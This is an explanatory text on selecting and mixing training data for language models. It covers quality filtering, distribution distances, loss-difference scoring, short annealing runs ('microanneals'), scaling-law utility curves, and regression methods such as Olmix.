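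Filtering out low-quality documents can improve a corpus, but a stricter filter is not always better. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) used a classifier to select pages similar to those that Reddit users had linked to. He trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 40 gigabytes of text each, with the classifier discarding anywhere from 41% to 93% of documents. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose and then fell. Because every model got the same amount of text, a shortage of data did not cause the fall.

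Gao attributes this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize hard for it. Light filtering mostly removes junk, but once the junk is gone, further filtering removes decent text that looks different from the trusted set. To check, he estimated how much of the remaining text resembled books. The share stayed roughly level until the filter was discarding about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts declined earlier, and accuracy on a test based on medical abstracts fell shortly after that kind of text became scarce.

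The point at which filtering becomes too strict depends heavily on the classifier. With the best classifier in DataComp-LM, keeping 10% of documents gave a higher average score than keeping 15% or 20%. Nait Saada and colleagues used a classifier with mathematical web pages as its trusted set, and science scores dipped at the strictest settings, probably because the selected text had become too specialised. A cut-off that worked for one source is therefore a poor guide for another. The language models that Ali and colleagues used as judges ranked documents in much the same order but gave quite different grades, so a rule like "keep everything above 3" keeps a different share of documents with each judge. Ali and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed percentage instead.

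### When more examples make a model worse

A clean source can still do harm if it comes from the wrong setting. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) study this problem in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, using medicine, where hospitals often pool their records to get enough examples. More examples usually reduce a model's errors, but records from a different hospital can make the training data less representative of the patients the model will serve.

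Let *δ* be a distance between two bodies of data, with 0 meaning that they have the same distribution. Suppose a developer has *n*₁ examples from one source and adds others from a second until there are *n* in total. If distances combined in a simple average, the distance from the training data to the target would be

*δ*(training, target) = (*n*₁/*n*) × *δ*(source 1, target) + (1 − *n*₁/*n*) × *δ*(source 2, target)

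With 1,500 examples at a distance of 0.1 and another 1,500 at a distance of 0.5, doubling the data would triple the distance to 0.3. Common measures of distance do not combine so neatly. For a broad family of them, Shen and colleagues prove that adding a source *k* with *n*ₖ examples cannot bring the training data closer to the target if

*δ*(source *k*, target) − *c* × *n*/*n*ₖ ≥ *δ*(training, target)

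Here the training data already includes the new source, and *c* is the amount by which the combined data's distance from the target falls below the weighted average of its parts' distances. Put simply, the new source must be clearly further from the target than the combined data is. The theorem covers only the harmful effect of adding the source, which is that a greater distance raises an upper limit on the model's error. The additional examples tend to lower the error itself, and the theorem does not determine which effect is larger.

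Shen and colleagues trained models to predict deaths in intensive care, using 1,500 patient stays from each of 12 American hospitals. They measured the chance that a model gave a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Adding records from hospital 443 improved predictions for patients at hospital 243, raising this figure by 0.08, but made them slightly worse for patients at hospital 420, lowering it by 0.01.

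They then looked for a quick way to predict such results. Differences between hospitals in age, sex, race and death rates did not correlate significantly with performance. A better method was to train a simple classifier to distinguish the candidate's records from the target's, then average its scores on the candidate's records. An average near 0.5 means the classifier can barely distinguish them, and an average near 1 means they are very different. Averaging log(*s*/(1 − *s*)) over the same records, where *s* is the classifier's score for a record, also estimates Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

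The classifier's average score had a correlation of −0.30 with how well a model trained at one hospital worked at another. This correlation is statistically clear but weak, accounting for only about 9% of the variation. It still helped in a case study. For hospital 199, a simple model trained on the hospital's own records scored 0.842. Adding data from the three closest hospitals raised this to 0.855, adding data from the three most distant lowered it to 0.826, and adding a mixture from all the others left it unchanged. However, data from the closest hospitals also widened the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups of patients from 0.198 to 0.448, although some groups were very small. For hospital 443, a neural network improved slightly even with data from the three most distant hospitals.

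Developers of general-purpose models can borrow the method, but their models have thousands of uses, whereas a hospital has a definite set of future patients. Measuring a source's distance to the existing corpus can mislead them, because a very different source may contain exactly what the corpus lacks. It makes more sense to measure the source's distance to examples of the capability they want to improve, and to check separately that other capabilities don't suffer.

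### Scoring text with two small models

Distances of this kind treat a source as a whole. Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues, in *CoLoR-Filter*, score each passage by whether a model that has learned from the target finds it easier to predict. The method uses two auxiliary models:

1. The prior model trains on ordinary web text.
2. The conditional model is a copy of the prior model that trains a little longer on the target text, such as books or test questions with their correct answers.

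The score of a passage *x* is the difference between the two models' losses:

score(*x*) = −log *p*(*x*, conditional model) + log *p*(*x*, prior model)

A lower score is better. If the loss on one passage falls from 3.4 to 3.0 after the additional training, its score is −0.4. A passage whose loss falls from 2.5 to 2.4 gets a worse score, −0.1, although both models predict it more easily than the first passage.

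The developer wants the training text that would make the target most probable, but can't train a model on every possible selection. By Bayes' rule, text is useful for predicting the target to the extent that the text becomes more probable once a model has seen the target. The developer can estimate that change with two models. Using only the conditional model takes less compute but doesn't work nearly as well, because it favours text that is easy to predict for any reason. In a comparison on eight multiple-choice tests, passages chosen by the difference in loss between the two models raised the average score by 2.8 points over random text, while passages chosen by the conditional model alone lowered it by 0.3.

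Models of 150 million parameters were large enough to choose text for a model of 1.2 billion. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues kept one passage in 64, the larger model matched one trained on 25 billion random tokens, using 25 times less data when the target was books and 11 times less when it was the eight tests. The reduction in computation was smaller because both small models also had to process the many rejected passages. When they kept one passage in 16, total computation, including selection, fell by a factor of about 5 for books and 2.7 for the tests.

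The gains were uneven. In the smaller models, scores rose by 7.4 points on easy science questions but fell by 4.6 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and by 3.9 on WinoGrande, the common-sense test that also gained little from benchmark-targeted ranking. Brandfonbrener and colleagues warn that both tests were very noisy at this size. They also tried the larger model on six tests they had not targeted. With a tenth of the data, it scored higher than the model trained on random text in three of them and lower in the other three.

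A developer could score a sample from each candidate source in the same way and compare the averages. This would be reasonable but is untested, since these experiments chose passages within a single web corpus. The method also scores each passage separately, so if a source contains a hundred versions of the same excellent explanation, all hundred will score well.

### What a source adds to the data already there

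The hundredth version of an explanation teaches a model much less than the first, so the value of a source depends on what the developer already has. The mathematical name for this pattern is submodularity. A measure of value *f* is submodular if, whenever *A* is part of a larger collection *B* and *x* is outside both,

*f*(*A* with *x*) − *f*(*A*) ≥ *f*(*B* with *x*) − *f*(*B*)

*How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (Bilmes, Bhatt and Das, 2026) proves that common scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from the amount of data, have this property. For a model of fixed size, the value of *n* examples under these laws is *c* − *b* × *n*^(−*β*), where *b*, *c* and *β* are constants. For example, if *b* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, going from 1 unit of data to 4 cuts the avoidable loss from 1 to 0.5. The next 12 units cut it by only half as much, to 0.25.

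A formula like this counts examples and ignores what they contain. Bilmes and colleagues get better predictions from a function called facility location, which measures how well a selection *X* represents a larger collection:

*f*(*X*) = Σᵢ maxⱼ similarity(*i*, *j*)

For each item *i* in the collection, the function finds the most similar item *j* in the selection, then adds up the similarities. An exact duplicate adds nothing to the total, but a document on a neglected subject adds a lot if the collection contains similar documents.

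Most of their evidence comes from photographs. With the same amount of training, some selections containing 5% of a large image collection produced better classifiers than others containing 20%. Facility location predicted these differences well. The Vendi score, a popular measure of variety, predicted them less well, and among selections with very high Vendi scores, accuracy fell as the score rose. Gao saw the same pattern with text filters, where a useful measure became misleading when he pushed it to an extreme. We don't yet know whether facility location works as well for choosing pretraining text.

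DataComp-LM does show with text that a source's value depends on its company. Li and colleagues took four web corpora and replaced a third of each with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and answers from a question-and-answer site. Many developers had treated these as premium sources. The average scores of 1.4-billion-parameter models were:

| Web corpus | Web text only | One third premium sources |
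|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| RedPajama's web text | 24.0 | 25.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 29.9 |

The additions helped the three weaker corpora and harmed the strongest. Even after the premium sources were filtered with the same classifier, books, code, papers and Wikipedia each lowered the average score. But these tests mostly measure language understanding, so a developer who rejected code because of the average score would have misjudged its value for programming. When Li and colleagues wanted a larger model that could also handle maths and programming, they added text for both.

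### Looking up transfer between languages

Sometimes other researchers have already done the expensive experiments. A developer who wants a better model in Catalan, which has relatively little text online, may wonder whether to add Spanish, French or English text. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of how much each of 38 languages helps or hinders the others.

They compared a model trained only on the target language with one trained on equal parts of the target and another language, and counted how many tokens the bilingual model needed to reach the same loss. If *d* is the number of tokens for the single-language model and *m* the number for the bilingual one, the transfer score is

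score = (2*d* − *m*) / *d*

A score of 0 means that the bilingual model needed twice as many tokens in total, and therefore the same amount of text in the target language, so the other language neither helped nor hurt. If *d* is 42 billion tokens, a bilingual model that needed 63 billion would score 0.5, and one that needed 126 billion would score −1.

Related languages helped each other most, as with Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, or Swedish and Norwegian. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Sharing a writing system mattered more than belonging to the same family. Pairs with the same script had an average score of −0.23, and pairs with different scripts averaged −0.39. Both averages are negative, so a partner language often hurts performance, and choosing it carefully may only reduce the harm.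 Adding languages hurt larger models less.

Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest of the 1,444 from other training results. The estimates fit the measured pairs well, with an *R*² of 0.85, but a developer about to spend heavily on one language should check whether its score was measured or estimated. The scores also reflect only how well a model predicts text, and Spanish web pages might make a model more fluent in Catalan without teaching it anything about Catalan law.

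### Price and permission

If a source looks useful after these checks, the developer still has to decide how much to pay for it. A rough starting point is the value of the computation it would save. If licensed text let the Olmo 3 team reach the same results with a tenth less computing, it would save about $275,000 of their $2.75 million computing budget. A company with a $500 million training run could justify paying $50 million for the same effect. A source might be worth more if a model can learn something from it that no amount of free text would provide. The licence terms also matter. A licence might cover only one model, or it might forbid the developer to publish the data, which would rule the source out for a fully open project.

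US courts have not fully settled whether a developer needs a licence at all. The main question is whether training counts as fair use, a legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) describes conflicting rulings. Two California judges found in favour of AI companies in June 2025, although one judge said that such copying will often be illegal. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used case summaries from the legal publisher Westlaw to train a rival search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so its ruling does not settle the question for language models. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Authors Alliance, 2026) reports that the combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against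 OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November.

A developer can be separately liable for how it obtained the text. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. A developer therefore needs a record of where each source came from, even if it expects to win any dispute over the training itself. For the legal assistant, the court rulings are the safest choice because US judges' opinions are free of copyright, unlike a publisher's summaries of the same cases.

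## Testing a candidate source with short training runs

Suppose the court rulings and the journal archive both pass these checks. The developer then has to train on each to find out which would help the legal assistant more. Training a small model from scratch on each source would be slow and might show very little, because a weak model fails most legal questions regardless of its training data. Developers therefore start with a capable model that has finished much of its pretraining and train it a little longer on a mixture that includes the new source, lowering the learning rate to zero as they go. Lowering the learning rate this way is called annealing, so the short run is called a microanneal.

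### How a microanneal works

Meta used this method to judge small datasets for Llama 3. It took a model with 8 billion parameters that was halfway through training and trained it on another 40 billion tokens, 30% from the new dataset and 70% from the usual mixture (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Meta found this more efficient than running scaling-law experiments for every small dataset. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) introduced much shorter runs, named "microanneals". Its 19 tests used 130 billion tokens in total, less than three full midtraining runs would use.

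For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues added a comparison run. Their standard procedure has five steps:

1. Take 5 billion tokens from the candidate source.
2. Add 5 billion tokens of web text.
3. Train a partly finished model on these 10 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate to zero.
4. Train another copy of the model in the same way on 10 billion tokens of web text alone.
5. Compare the two models' test scores.

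The difference estimates what the source adds beyond more training on web text. Step 4 matters because annealing can improve a model even when the data stays the same. Annealing OLMo 2 on another 50 billion tokens of its old pretraining mixture raised its average on a group of standard tests by 4.4 points and its MMLU score by 2.0. Without a comparison run, the developer of the legal assistant might credit the court rulings with an improvement that any decent text would have produced.

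These tests are cheap. At the speed Ettinger and colleagues report for midtraining their 7-billion-parameter model, training on 10 billion tokens takes about 327 processor-hours and would cost about $650 at $2 per processor-hour. The web-only run costs the same, but a developer can reuse it for every candidate source tested on the same starting model.

A microanneal can also show what a source makes worse, if the developer checks more than one benchmark. Ettinger and colleagues had a language model turn discussions from academic parts of Reddit into multiple-choice questions. Compared with web text alone, this data raised the MMLU score from 55.6 to 58.8. But the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 22.4 to 21.2, and on HumanEval, a test of Python programming, it fell from 16.0 to 14.5.

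The comparison run can use data other than web text. Ettinger and colleagues tested some of their reasoning data against a run that already included good maths and code. One set, which demonstrates habits such as checking an answer and backtracking from a mistake, still added about 14 points in maths. This test was harder than a comparison with web text and closer to the team's decision, since the final mixture would contain maths and code anyway. The AI company Reflection does something similar for Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters. Half of each test mixture is the new source and half is the last stable mixture, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection also makes its runs exactly repeatable, so when the loss suddenly jumps, its researchers can find the batch responsible and look for corrupted or repetitive text.

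### Testing complete mixtures

In a microanneal, half the data comes from the source being tested and the other half is web text. In the real midtraining run, that source might make up 5% of the data, alongside twenty others. So Ettinger and colleagues also ran integration tests, which train a model on a complete candidate mixture of 100 billion tokens. They completed five rounds while the microanneals continued. In each round, they added sources that had done well in microanneals and kept the strong ones from earlier rounds. On the smaller model, one integration test would cost about $6,500 at the same speed and price.

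They then put each model through instruction tuning, which means training it on example requests and answers, and tested it again. This checks whether an improvement in the base model is still there once the model has become an assistant. They report three of the five rounds:

| Mixture | Base model average | Maths | Code | Average after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 49.7 | 47.4 | 23.4 | 35.2 |
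| Round 3 | 50.7 | 48.7 | 24.4 | 35.3 |
| Round 5 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 27.7 | 37.3 |

Between rounds 1 and 3, the base model's average rose by 1.0, but the average after instruction tuning rose by only 0.1. The averages cover different tests, so they aren't strictly comparable, but much of the early progress seems to have helped the finished assistant little. Both averages rose in round 5. That was also the first round in which the team had removed leaked test questions from the data, so the real improvement was probably larger than the table shows.

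Small gains could still be luck. The team midtrained its 32-billion-parameter model twice on the same mixture, in a different random order each time, and then averaged the two models' parameters. The averaged model beat one run by 2.9 points in maths and the other by 1.6, so the two runs differed by 1.3 points even though they used the same data.

Integration tests can also measure how sources compete. Ettinger and colleagues trained on one mixture with no maths, code or reasoning data. It scored 27.5 in maths, compared with 57.3 for the final mixture, and hardly any better on general questions. Another mixture left out question-and-answer and instruction data to make room for more maths and code. Its maths score rose to 60.8, but its score on multiple-choice questions outside science fell from 77.4 to 69.6. The final mixture avoids that loss but scores a few points lower in maths.

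Data sources that have drawbacks individually may do well as a group. In a microanneal, the team's new reasoning data lowered the MMLU score from 55.2 to 53.7. But when the team replaced all the reasoning and instruction data in an intermediate mixture with other text, the model did worse on every group of tests, and its average score fell from 50.7 to 48.8.

Overlap between sources makes it harder to tell how much each one contributes. In its report on the model MAI-Base-1, Microsoft AI (2026) says that when two datasets contain the same document, it keeps only the copy in the dataset it ranks higher. Changing one dataset can therefore move documents out of another without adding anything new to the corpus. A test that switches a source on or off could then credit that source for text the developer already had.

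Another approach is to judge data only after instruction tuning. *MIRA* (2026), which presents a way to select midtraining data, midtrains the same 14-billion-parameter coding model on different selections of 25 billion tokens, including a random one, and compares the models' scores after instruction tuning. Only the data differs between the runs. Testing after tuning comes closer to measuring what users will notice, but each comparison takes longer.

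### Olmo 3's search for maths data

The most thorough search that Ettinger and colleagues describe was for maths data. They considered 25 sources, ran 80 microanneals and chose five, four of which they had made themselves. If every run had used 10 billion tokens, the search would have cost about $52,000, or about 2% of the cost of training the 32-billion-parameter model.

Dolmino-1 math is the OLMo 2 maths data, which the team designed to improve GSM8K scores. TinyMATH contains 100 new variations on each of the 7,500 training problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. One part has solutions in Python and the other has conversations that explain them, and the team counts the two as separate sources. CraneMath and MegaMatt are maths web pages that a language model has rewritten to be clearer.

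| Source | Source tokens in the test | Gain on MATH | Gain on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolmino-1 math | 5.0 billion | 10.4 | 38.2 |
| TinyMATH (both parts) | 1.15 billion | 13.2 | 13.9 |
| CraneMath | 4.3 billion | 18.5 | 27.4 |
| MegaMatt | 2.7 billion | 8.0 | 13.0 |

(For MegaMatt, the figures in Ettinger and colleagues' appendix imply a MATH gain of about 10.5.)

To save effort across so many tests, the team measured each gain against the same model before annealing, rather than against a web-only run. The gains therefore include whatever the extra training would have achieved without the new source. When OLMo 2's developers annealed on the old mixture alone, the score on 200 GSM8K questions went from 28.5 to 27.0, which is no real change, so web text probably explains little of a 38-point gain on GSM8K. There is no similar figure for MATH. The TinyMATH test also lasted about 2.3 billion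 tokens and the Dolmino-1 test 10 billion, so the amount to subtract may differ from row to row. The table is good evidence that all four sources help, but weaker evidence about which is better when the gains are close.

A test of a new biology corpus has the same weakness. *TheBioCollection* (2026) compares the trained model only with its starting point, which its developers had not trained on any biology corpus. The gains in biology therefore probably came from biology text. But the general text included in the run to prevent forgetting also contained biology-heavy papers from PubMed and bioRxiv. A run on that general text alone would have separated its effect from that of the new corpus.

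Ettinger and colleagues also divided each gain by the number of source tokens. TinyMATH's Python solutions gained the most per token, at 20.7 points on MATH per billion, but only 0.24 billion tokens of them exist, so the actual gain was about 5 points. Dividing by tokens favours small sources, because a model usually learns the most from the first examples it sees of anything. The TinyMATH run also lowered the MMLU score by about 2 points, while CraneMath left it unchanged. Ettinger and colleagues suspect "overcooking", where a model specialises so heavily in one test that it loses more general abilities.

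### Rebuilding datasets because of their licences

Two of the best maths datasets that the team tested, SwallowMath and MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max, contain text rewritten by Meta's Llama models. Under the Llama licence, any model trained on that text would need "Llama" in its name. The team wanted to release data that anyone could use freely, so it used Qwen models, which have more permissive terms, to recreate SwallowMath as CraneMath and part of MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max as MegaMatt.

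MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max has more than 70 billion tokens, but in microanneals it was clearly less effective than SwallowMath, so the team rewrote only the more recent web pages and stopped at 3.9 billion tokens.

A rebuilt dataset needs its own test, because a different model will write different text. Training on CraneMath, a rebuilt version of SwallowMath, raised the MATH score by 18.5 points, compared with 16.0 for the original. But the CraneMath run used more maths tokens, and the gains per billion tokens were almost equal, at 4.3 points for CraneMath and 4.4 for SwallowMath. SwallowCode is a set of rewritten Python programs, and its rebuilt version, CraneCode, was less successful at first. With 5 billion tokens of each, CraneCode raised the HumanEval score by 5.0 points and SwallowCode raised it by 10.3.

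A developer with no other evidence might have dropped CraneCode. But when the team trained on 12.5 billion tokens of it, the gain on HumanEval rose to 13.5 points, so the short run had seriously understated the source's value. The result was less encouraging on MBPP, another set of Python problems, where the model scored 27.1 before annealing, 34.9 after the short run and 31.7 after the longer one. The longer run also gave the model more web text and more time at a low learning rate. There was no web-only run of the same length, so it is unclear how much these differences contributed.

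### Fitting a curve for each source

CraneCode's results suggest testing a source at several sizes. Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2025), in *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training*, turn this into a method for deciding which source to pay for. They define the utility of a dataset *D* as

*U*(*D*) = *S*_base − *S*_D

where *S*_D is the model's score after a run in which *D* supplies 10% of the tokens, and *S*_base is its score after an equally long run on the usual mixture. The comparison run is therefore part of the definition. For most tests they use the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer. On a question with two options, a model that gives the correct one a probability of 0.8 scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, and a certain, correct model scores 0. Lower scores are better, so a positive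 utility means that the source helped. Like loss, the Brier score can change even when accuracy does not.

They tested each source in runs of up to six lengths, from about 2 billion to 75 billion tokens. Because the source always supplies 10%, the amount of new data ranged from 0.21 billion to 7.5 billion tokens, with no repetition. They then fitted a curve to the results. In an appendix they write it as

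*U* = *a* + *b* × log(*c*)

where *c* is the computation spent on the source. A source with a high *a* is useful even in small amounts. A source with a high *b* gains more from each doubling, so it eventually overtakes any source with a lower *b*.

In one case from the medical experiment, the better source depended on the budget. One source was web text that a classifier had picked out as medically informative. For the other, a small language model rephrased the best of these pages in several styles, including questions and answers. The rephrased text was better at small budgets, but its benefit levelled off as the budget grew, while the benefit of the filtered text kept rising and overtook it. Someone relying on a single small test would have chosen the wrong source for a large project.

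Ostapenko and colleagues think the rephrased text did poorly at scale because it lacked variety. It came from fewer original documents and contained a smaller share of distinct word sequences. They saw a milder version of the same pattern in maths. TinyGSM, a set of generated word problems with Python solutions, tended to be better at small budgets, while a version rewritten as conversations improved more with size. Both versions were synthetic, so generated text does not necessarily stop being useful early.

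The curves rest on limited evidence. Ostapenko and colleagues ran each source only once at each length, and they warn that the results for rephrased text varied a lot in the shortest runs, where an odd result can tilt the whole curve. The longest test of rephrased text used only 3.8 billion tokens of it. They believe large amounts of rephrased text would eventually do harm, but a logarithmic curve can't show this because it can't rise and then fall. Nobody has checked whether the rankings would stay the same with a share other than 10%, or in far longer runs.

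### Choosing between sources with different costs

The developer can use the curves to compare what each source would do for the same money. If source *i* costs *c*ᵢ per token, a budget of *C* buys *C*/*c*ᵢ tokens, so the developer should choose the source with the highest *U*ᵢ(*C*/*c*ᵢ).

Here are two invented sources for the legal assistant. Filtered court rulings cost $500 per billion tokens. A billion tokens raise the legal score by 1 point, and each doubling adds another point. Rewritten rulings cost $2,000 per billion tokens. A billion tokens raise the score by 3 points, but each doubling adds only half a point.

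| Budget | Filtered rulings | Rewritten rulings |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 2 billion tokens, 2.0 points | 0.5 billion tokens, 2.5 points |
| $2,000 | 4 billion tokens, 3.0 points | 1 billion tokens, 3.0 points |
| $8,000 | 16 billion tokens, 5.0 points | 4 billion tokens, 4.0 points |

In a microanneal with 4 billion tokens of each source, the rewritten rulings would beat the filtered rulings by 4.0 points to 3.0. But a developer with $8,000 to spend would be wrong to choose them, because the same money buys four times as many filtered rulings.

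Including training costs can change the answer again. If rulings make up 10% of the training data, each billion tokens of rulings requires 10 billion tokens of training, which adds about $650 at Olmo 3's speed and price. This brings the full cost per billion tokens to $1,150 for filtered rulings and $2,650 for rewritten ones. With a total budget of $8,000, the developer could afford about 7 billion tokens of filtered rulings or 3 billion of rewritten ones, and either would raise the score by about 3.8 points. Ostapenko and colleagues suggest leaving out the training cost if the developer will reuse the data for many models, and including it if one budget has to cover both data and training.

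The tests cost money too. Six runs for one source add up to about 147 billion tokens, or roughly $9,600 at the same price. To show that this is worth paying, Ostapenko and colleagues estimate that generating 100 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model would cost $500,000 to $1 million. Their own inputs give a much lower figure. They assume two operations per parameter for each token, processors that perform 300 trillion operations a second, and a price of $2 per processor-hour:

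2 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁹) = 1.4 × 10²² operations

1.4 × 10²² / (3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 47 million seconds ≈ 13,000 hours

13,000 hours × $2 = $26,000

The cost would reach $500,000 only if the processors ran at about 5% of that speed. Text generation often runs well below full speed, so the real cost could easily exceed $26,000, but the paper doesn't account for this. The mistake doesn't affect the medical results, where the curves crossed regardless of price, but it weakens the financial case for testing every source at six sizes. Spending $9,600 to avoid a bad $500,000 purchase is an easy decision, but for a $26,000 purchase, two or three short runs may be enough.

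### When the format of the data raises the score

A source can raise a test score by teaching the model how to take the test. Ostapenko and colleagues checked for this with their rephrased medical text, which included multiple-choice questions in the style of MMLU. When they took those questions out, the model's scores on medical multiple-choice tests fell below those of the comparison run. Then they added MMLU-style questions to Wikipedia articles unrelated to medicine, and scores on the medical tests rose considerably.

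They got steadier results when the test program measured the probability the model assigned to the text of each answer as a continuation of the question, instead of having the model choose a letter. With this format, removing the multiple-choice questions from the medical text made little difference, and adding them to unrelated articles had no visible effect, so it is the better test of what a source teaches.

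A short run can also make a useful source look worthless if the source's format doesn't suit the test. Marin's developers, who were building an open model with 8 billion parameters, ran microanneals in which sources such as Wikipedia and scientific papers replaced 30% of the usual mixture. The models got better at predicting similar text, but none beat the comparison run on benchmark tasks. The developers suspected that ordinary web text contains more quizzes and worked examples, which help a model learn how to respond to test questions. So they gave half of the 30% to FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions and questions. Most of the sources then beat the comparison run, but FLAN did worse than that run when it filled the whole 30%. This suggests that the models needed both FLAN's question format and the other sources' content.

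Rewriting a source as questions and answers can supply both. *Different Data Ablations on Cooldown Annealing* reports that science pages rewritten this way raised scores on MMLU's science questions by about two points over web text alone. This roughly matched the result of a run with about 2.6 times as many tokens of ordinary science pages. However, Ostapenko and colleagues' experiment with Wikipedia makes it hard to know how much of the two-point gain comes from the science content.

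OLMo 2 reports an even larger effect with TinyGSM. The model scored 28.5 on 200 GSM8K questions before annealing, 25.0 after training on the version with solutions in code, and 65.5 after training on the same kind of problems rewritten in plain language. With 200 questions, the small drop could be chance, but the rise is too large for that. The second run was also twice as long, but that is unlikely to explain a 40-point difference.

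Some format effects are technical faults. Ettinger and colleagues tested instruction data that contained special markers for the start and end of each turn in a chat. The model began printing these markers in its answers, so the test program could no longer read the answers, and the GSM8K score fell from 49.4 to 0. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46.0. A developer who saw only the score of 0 might have rejected good data.

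Leaked test questions can also produce a false gain. *Medical Data Anneal*, a log of experiments with medical data, describes an improvement on MMLU that the team came to doubt. In a search for shared ten-word sequences, one dataset had an overlap score of 0.195 with MMLU, while the other two scored 0.01 or less, so the team decided to repeat the run without that dataset. But leaks don't always raise scores. Ettinger and colleagues found all of GSM8K in their midtraining data, yet the model scored higher after they removed it, probably because the leaked questions were formatted differently from the test.

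Microsoft AI avoids many of these problems by measuring loss on private text. It has nearly 40 collections, including worked solutions it commissioned from experts and code from internal projects, and it checks that none of them appear in the training data. The model only has to predict the text, so it can't lose points for a missing box around an answer or the wrong kind of line break, both of which had distorted the company's earlier experiments. However, Marin's models got better at predicting scientific text without getting better at tasks, so a developer who selects data by loss still needs to check, preferably after instruction tuning, that the finished model can use what it has learned.

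## Setting how much of the new source to use

If the court rulings do better than the journal archive, the developer still has to decide whether they should make up 0.5% of the training data or 5%. A microanneal can't show which share is better, because it tests only one, usually much larger than the final share. Developers can set the share with a simple rule, or train many small models on different mixtures and use the results to predict the best mixture.

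### Rules that need no experiments

Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, survey the simple rules. Proportional sampling gives each domain the share it has of the available text, and uniform sampling gives every domain the same share. Temperature sampling falls between the two. If *p*ᵢ is domain *i*'s share of the available text, its share of the training data is

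*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

where *T* is a number that the developer chooses. With *T* = 1, this is the same as proportional sampling, and higher values bring the shares closer together. If a corpus is 90% English and 10% Catalan, *T* = 2 gives 75% English and 25% Catalan. Multilingual models have used values from 1.43 to 3.33.

These rules require almost no computation and behave predictably, so researchers still use them as baselines. But they depend only on how much text each domain has, not on how useful that text is.

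### Predicting results from many small models

DoReMi, an automatic method from 2023, trains a small proxy model and raises the shares of the domains where that model has the most left to learn. The developer then trains the large model on the resulting mixture. This takes only one or two proxy runs, but it chooses the mixture based on how well the model predicts the text in each domain, and developers usually care more about specific capabilities.

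Many later methods build on RegMix, the topic-weighting method that failed to beat random selection from ClimbMix in the largest models tested. They have three steps:

1. Train many proxy models, each on a different mixture, and test them all.
2. Fit a regression, which is a formula that predicts the test result from the shares.
3. Find the mixture with the best predicted result.

RegMix's main experiment used 17 domains and 512 proxy models, each trained on 1 billion tokens. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, reanalysed those runs with a formula that chemists and food scientists use for recipes:

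predicted loss = Σᵢ *β*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σᵢⱼ *β*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ

Here *x*ᵢ is the share of domain *i*, and the second sum covers every pair of domains. A negative *β*ᵢⱼ means that domains *i* and *j* together lower the loss more than their separate effects would suggest.

Scientific papers, code and court documents looked poor when judged by their separate effects, but all three had strong negative pair effects with web text. The pair effect for court documents was −2.31, so in a mixture with 70% web text and 5% court documents, this term lowers the predicted loss by about 0.08. The emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron had the best separate effect, so a developer who ranked the domains that way could have kept the emails and dropped the court documents. These figures apply only to the validation loss that the runs measured, and a different test could change them.

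### How Olmix chooses the shares

Methods of this kind differ, often for no stated reason, in how many proxies they train, which formula they fit and how they search for the best mixture. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) tested these choices one at a time while developing Olmo 3. For most of the tests, they divided a web corpus into the 24 WebOrganizer topics. They measured each model's bits-per-byte on the correct answers to 52 maths, coding and question-answering tasks.

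They recommend a log-linear formula, with a separate fit for each task *i*:

*f*ᵢ(*p*) = *c*ᵢ + exp(*A*ᵢ · *p*)

The list *p* contains the shares of the *m* domains, and the list *A*ᵢ contains one number for each domain. *A*ᵢ · *p* is the sum of the shares, each multiplied by its domain's number. The score can't fall below the constant *c*ᵢ, whatever the mixture.

For example, suppose that on a legal test *c* is 0.4, and *A* is −0.5 for web text and −3.5 for court rulings. With web text alone, the formula predicts 0.4 + exp(−0.5), or about 1.01 bits per byte. Making rulings 10% of the mixture lowers this to 0.85, and making them 20% lowers it to 0.73. The first 10% lowers the prediction by 0.16 and the next 10% by only 0.12, so the formula predicts diminishing returns.

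With *m* domains, each fit has *m* + 1 unknown numbers, so it needs at least *m* + 1 proxy runs. Chen and colleagues tried between one and five times this minimum with 6, 12, 18 and 24 domains. The error was always close to zero at three times the minimum or more, so they recommend at least 3(*m* + 1) runs, or 75 for 24 domains. Earlier researchers had assumed that the number of runs had to grow with the square of the number of domains.

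The best-fitting formula also depends on the number of runs, which may explain why earlier papers disagreed. The log-linear formula fitted best from 75 runs onward, but a different one fitted best with 25. The decision trees that RegMix uses needed more than 118 runs to fit well.

Fitting a separate formula to each task also helped. Models with 1 billion parameters averaged 0.765 bits-per-byte when trained on mixtures chosen this way, compared with 0.774 when a single formula predicted the average of all the tasks.

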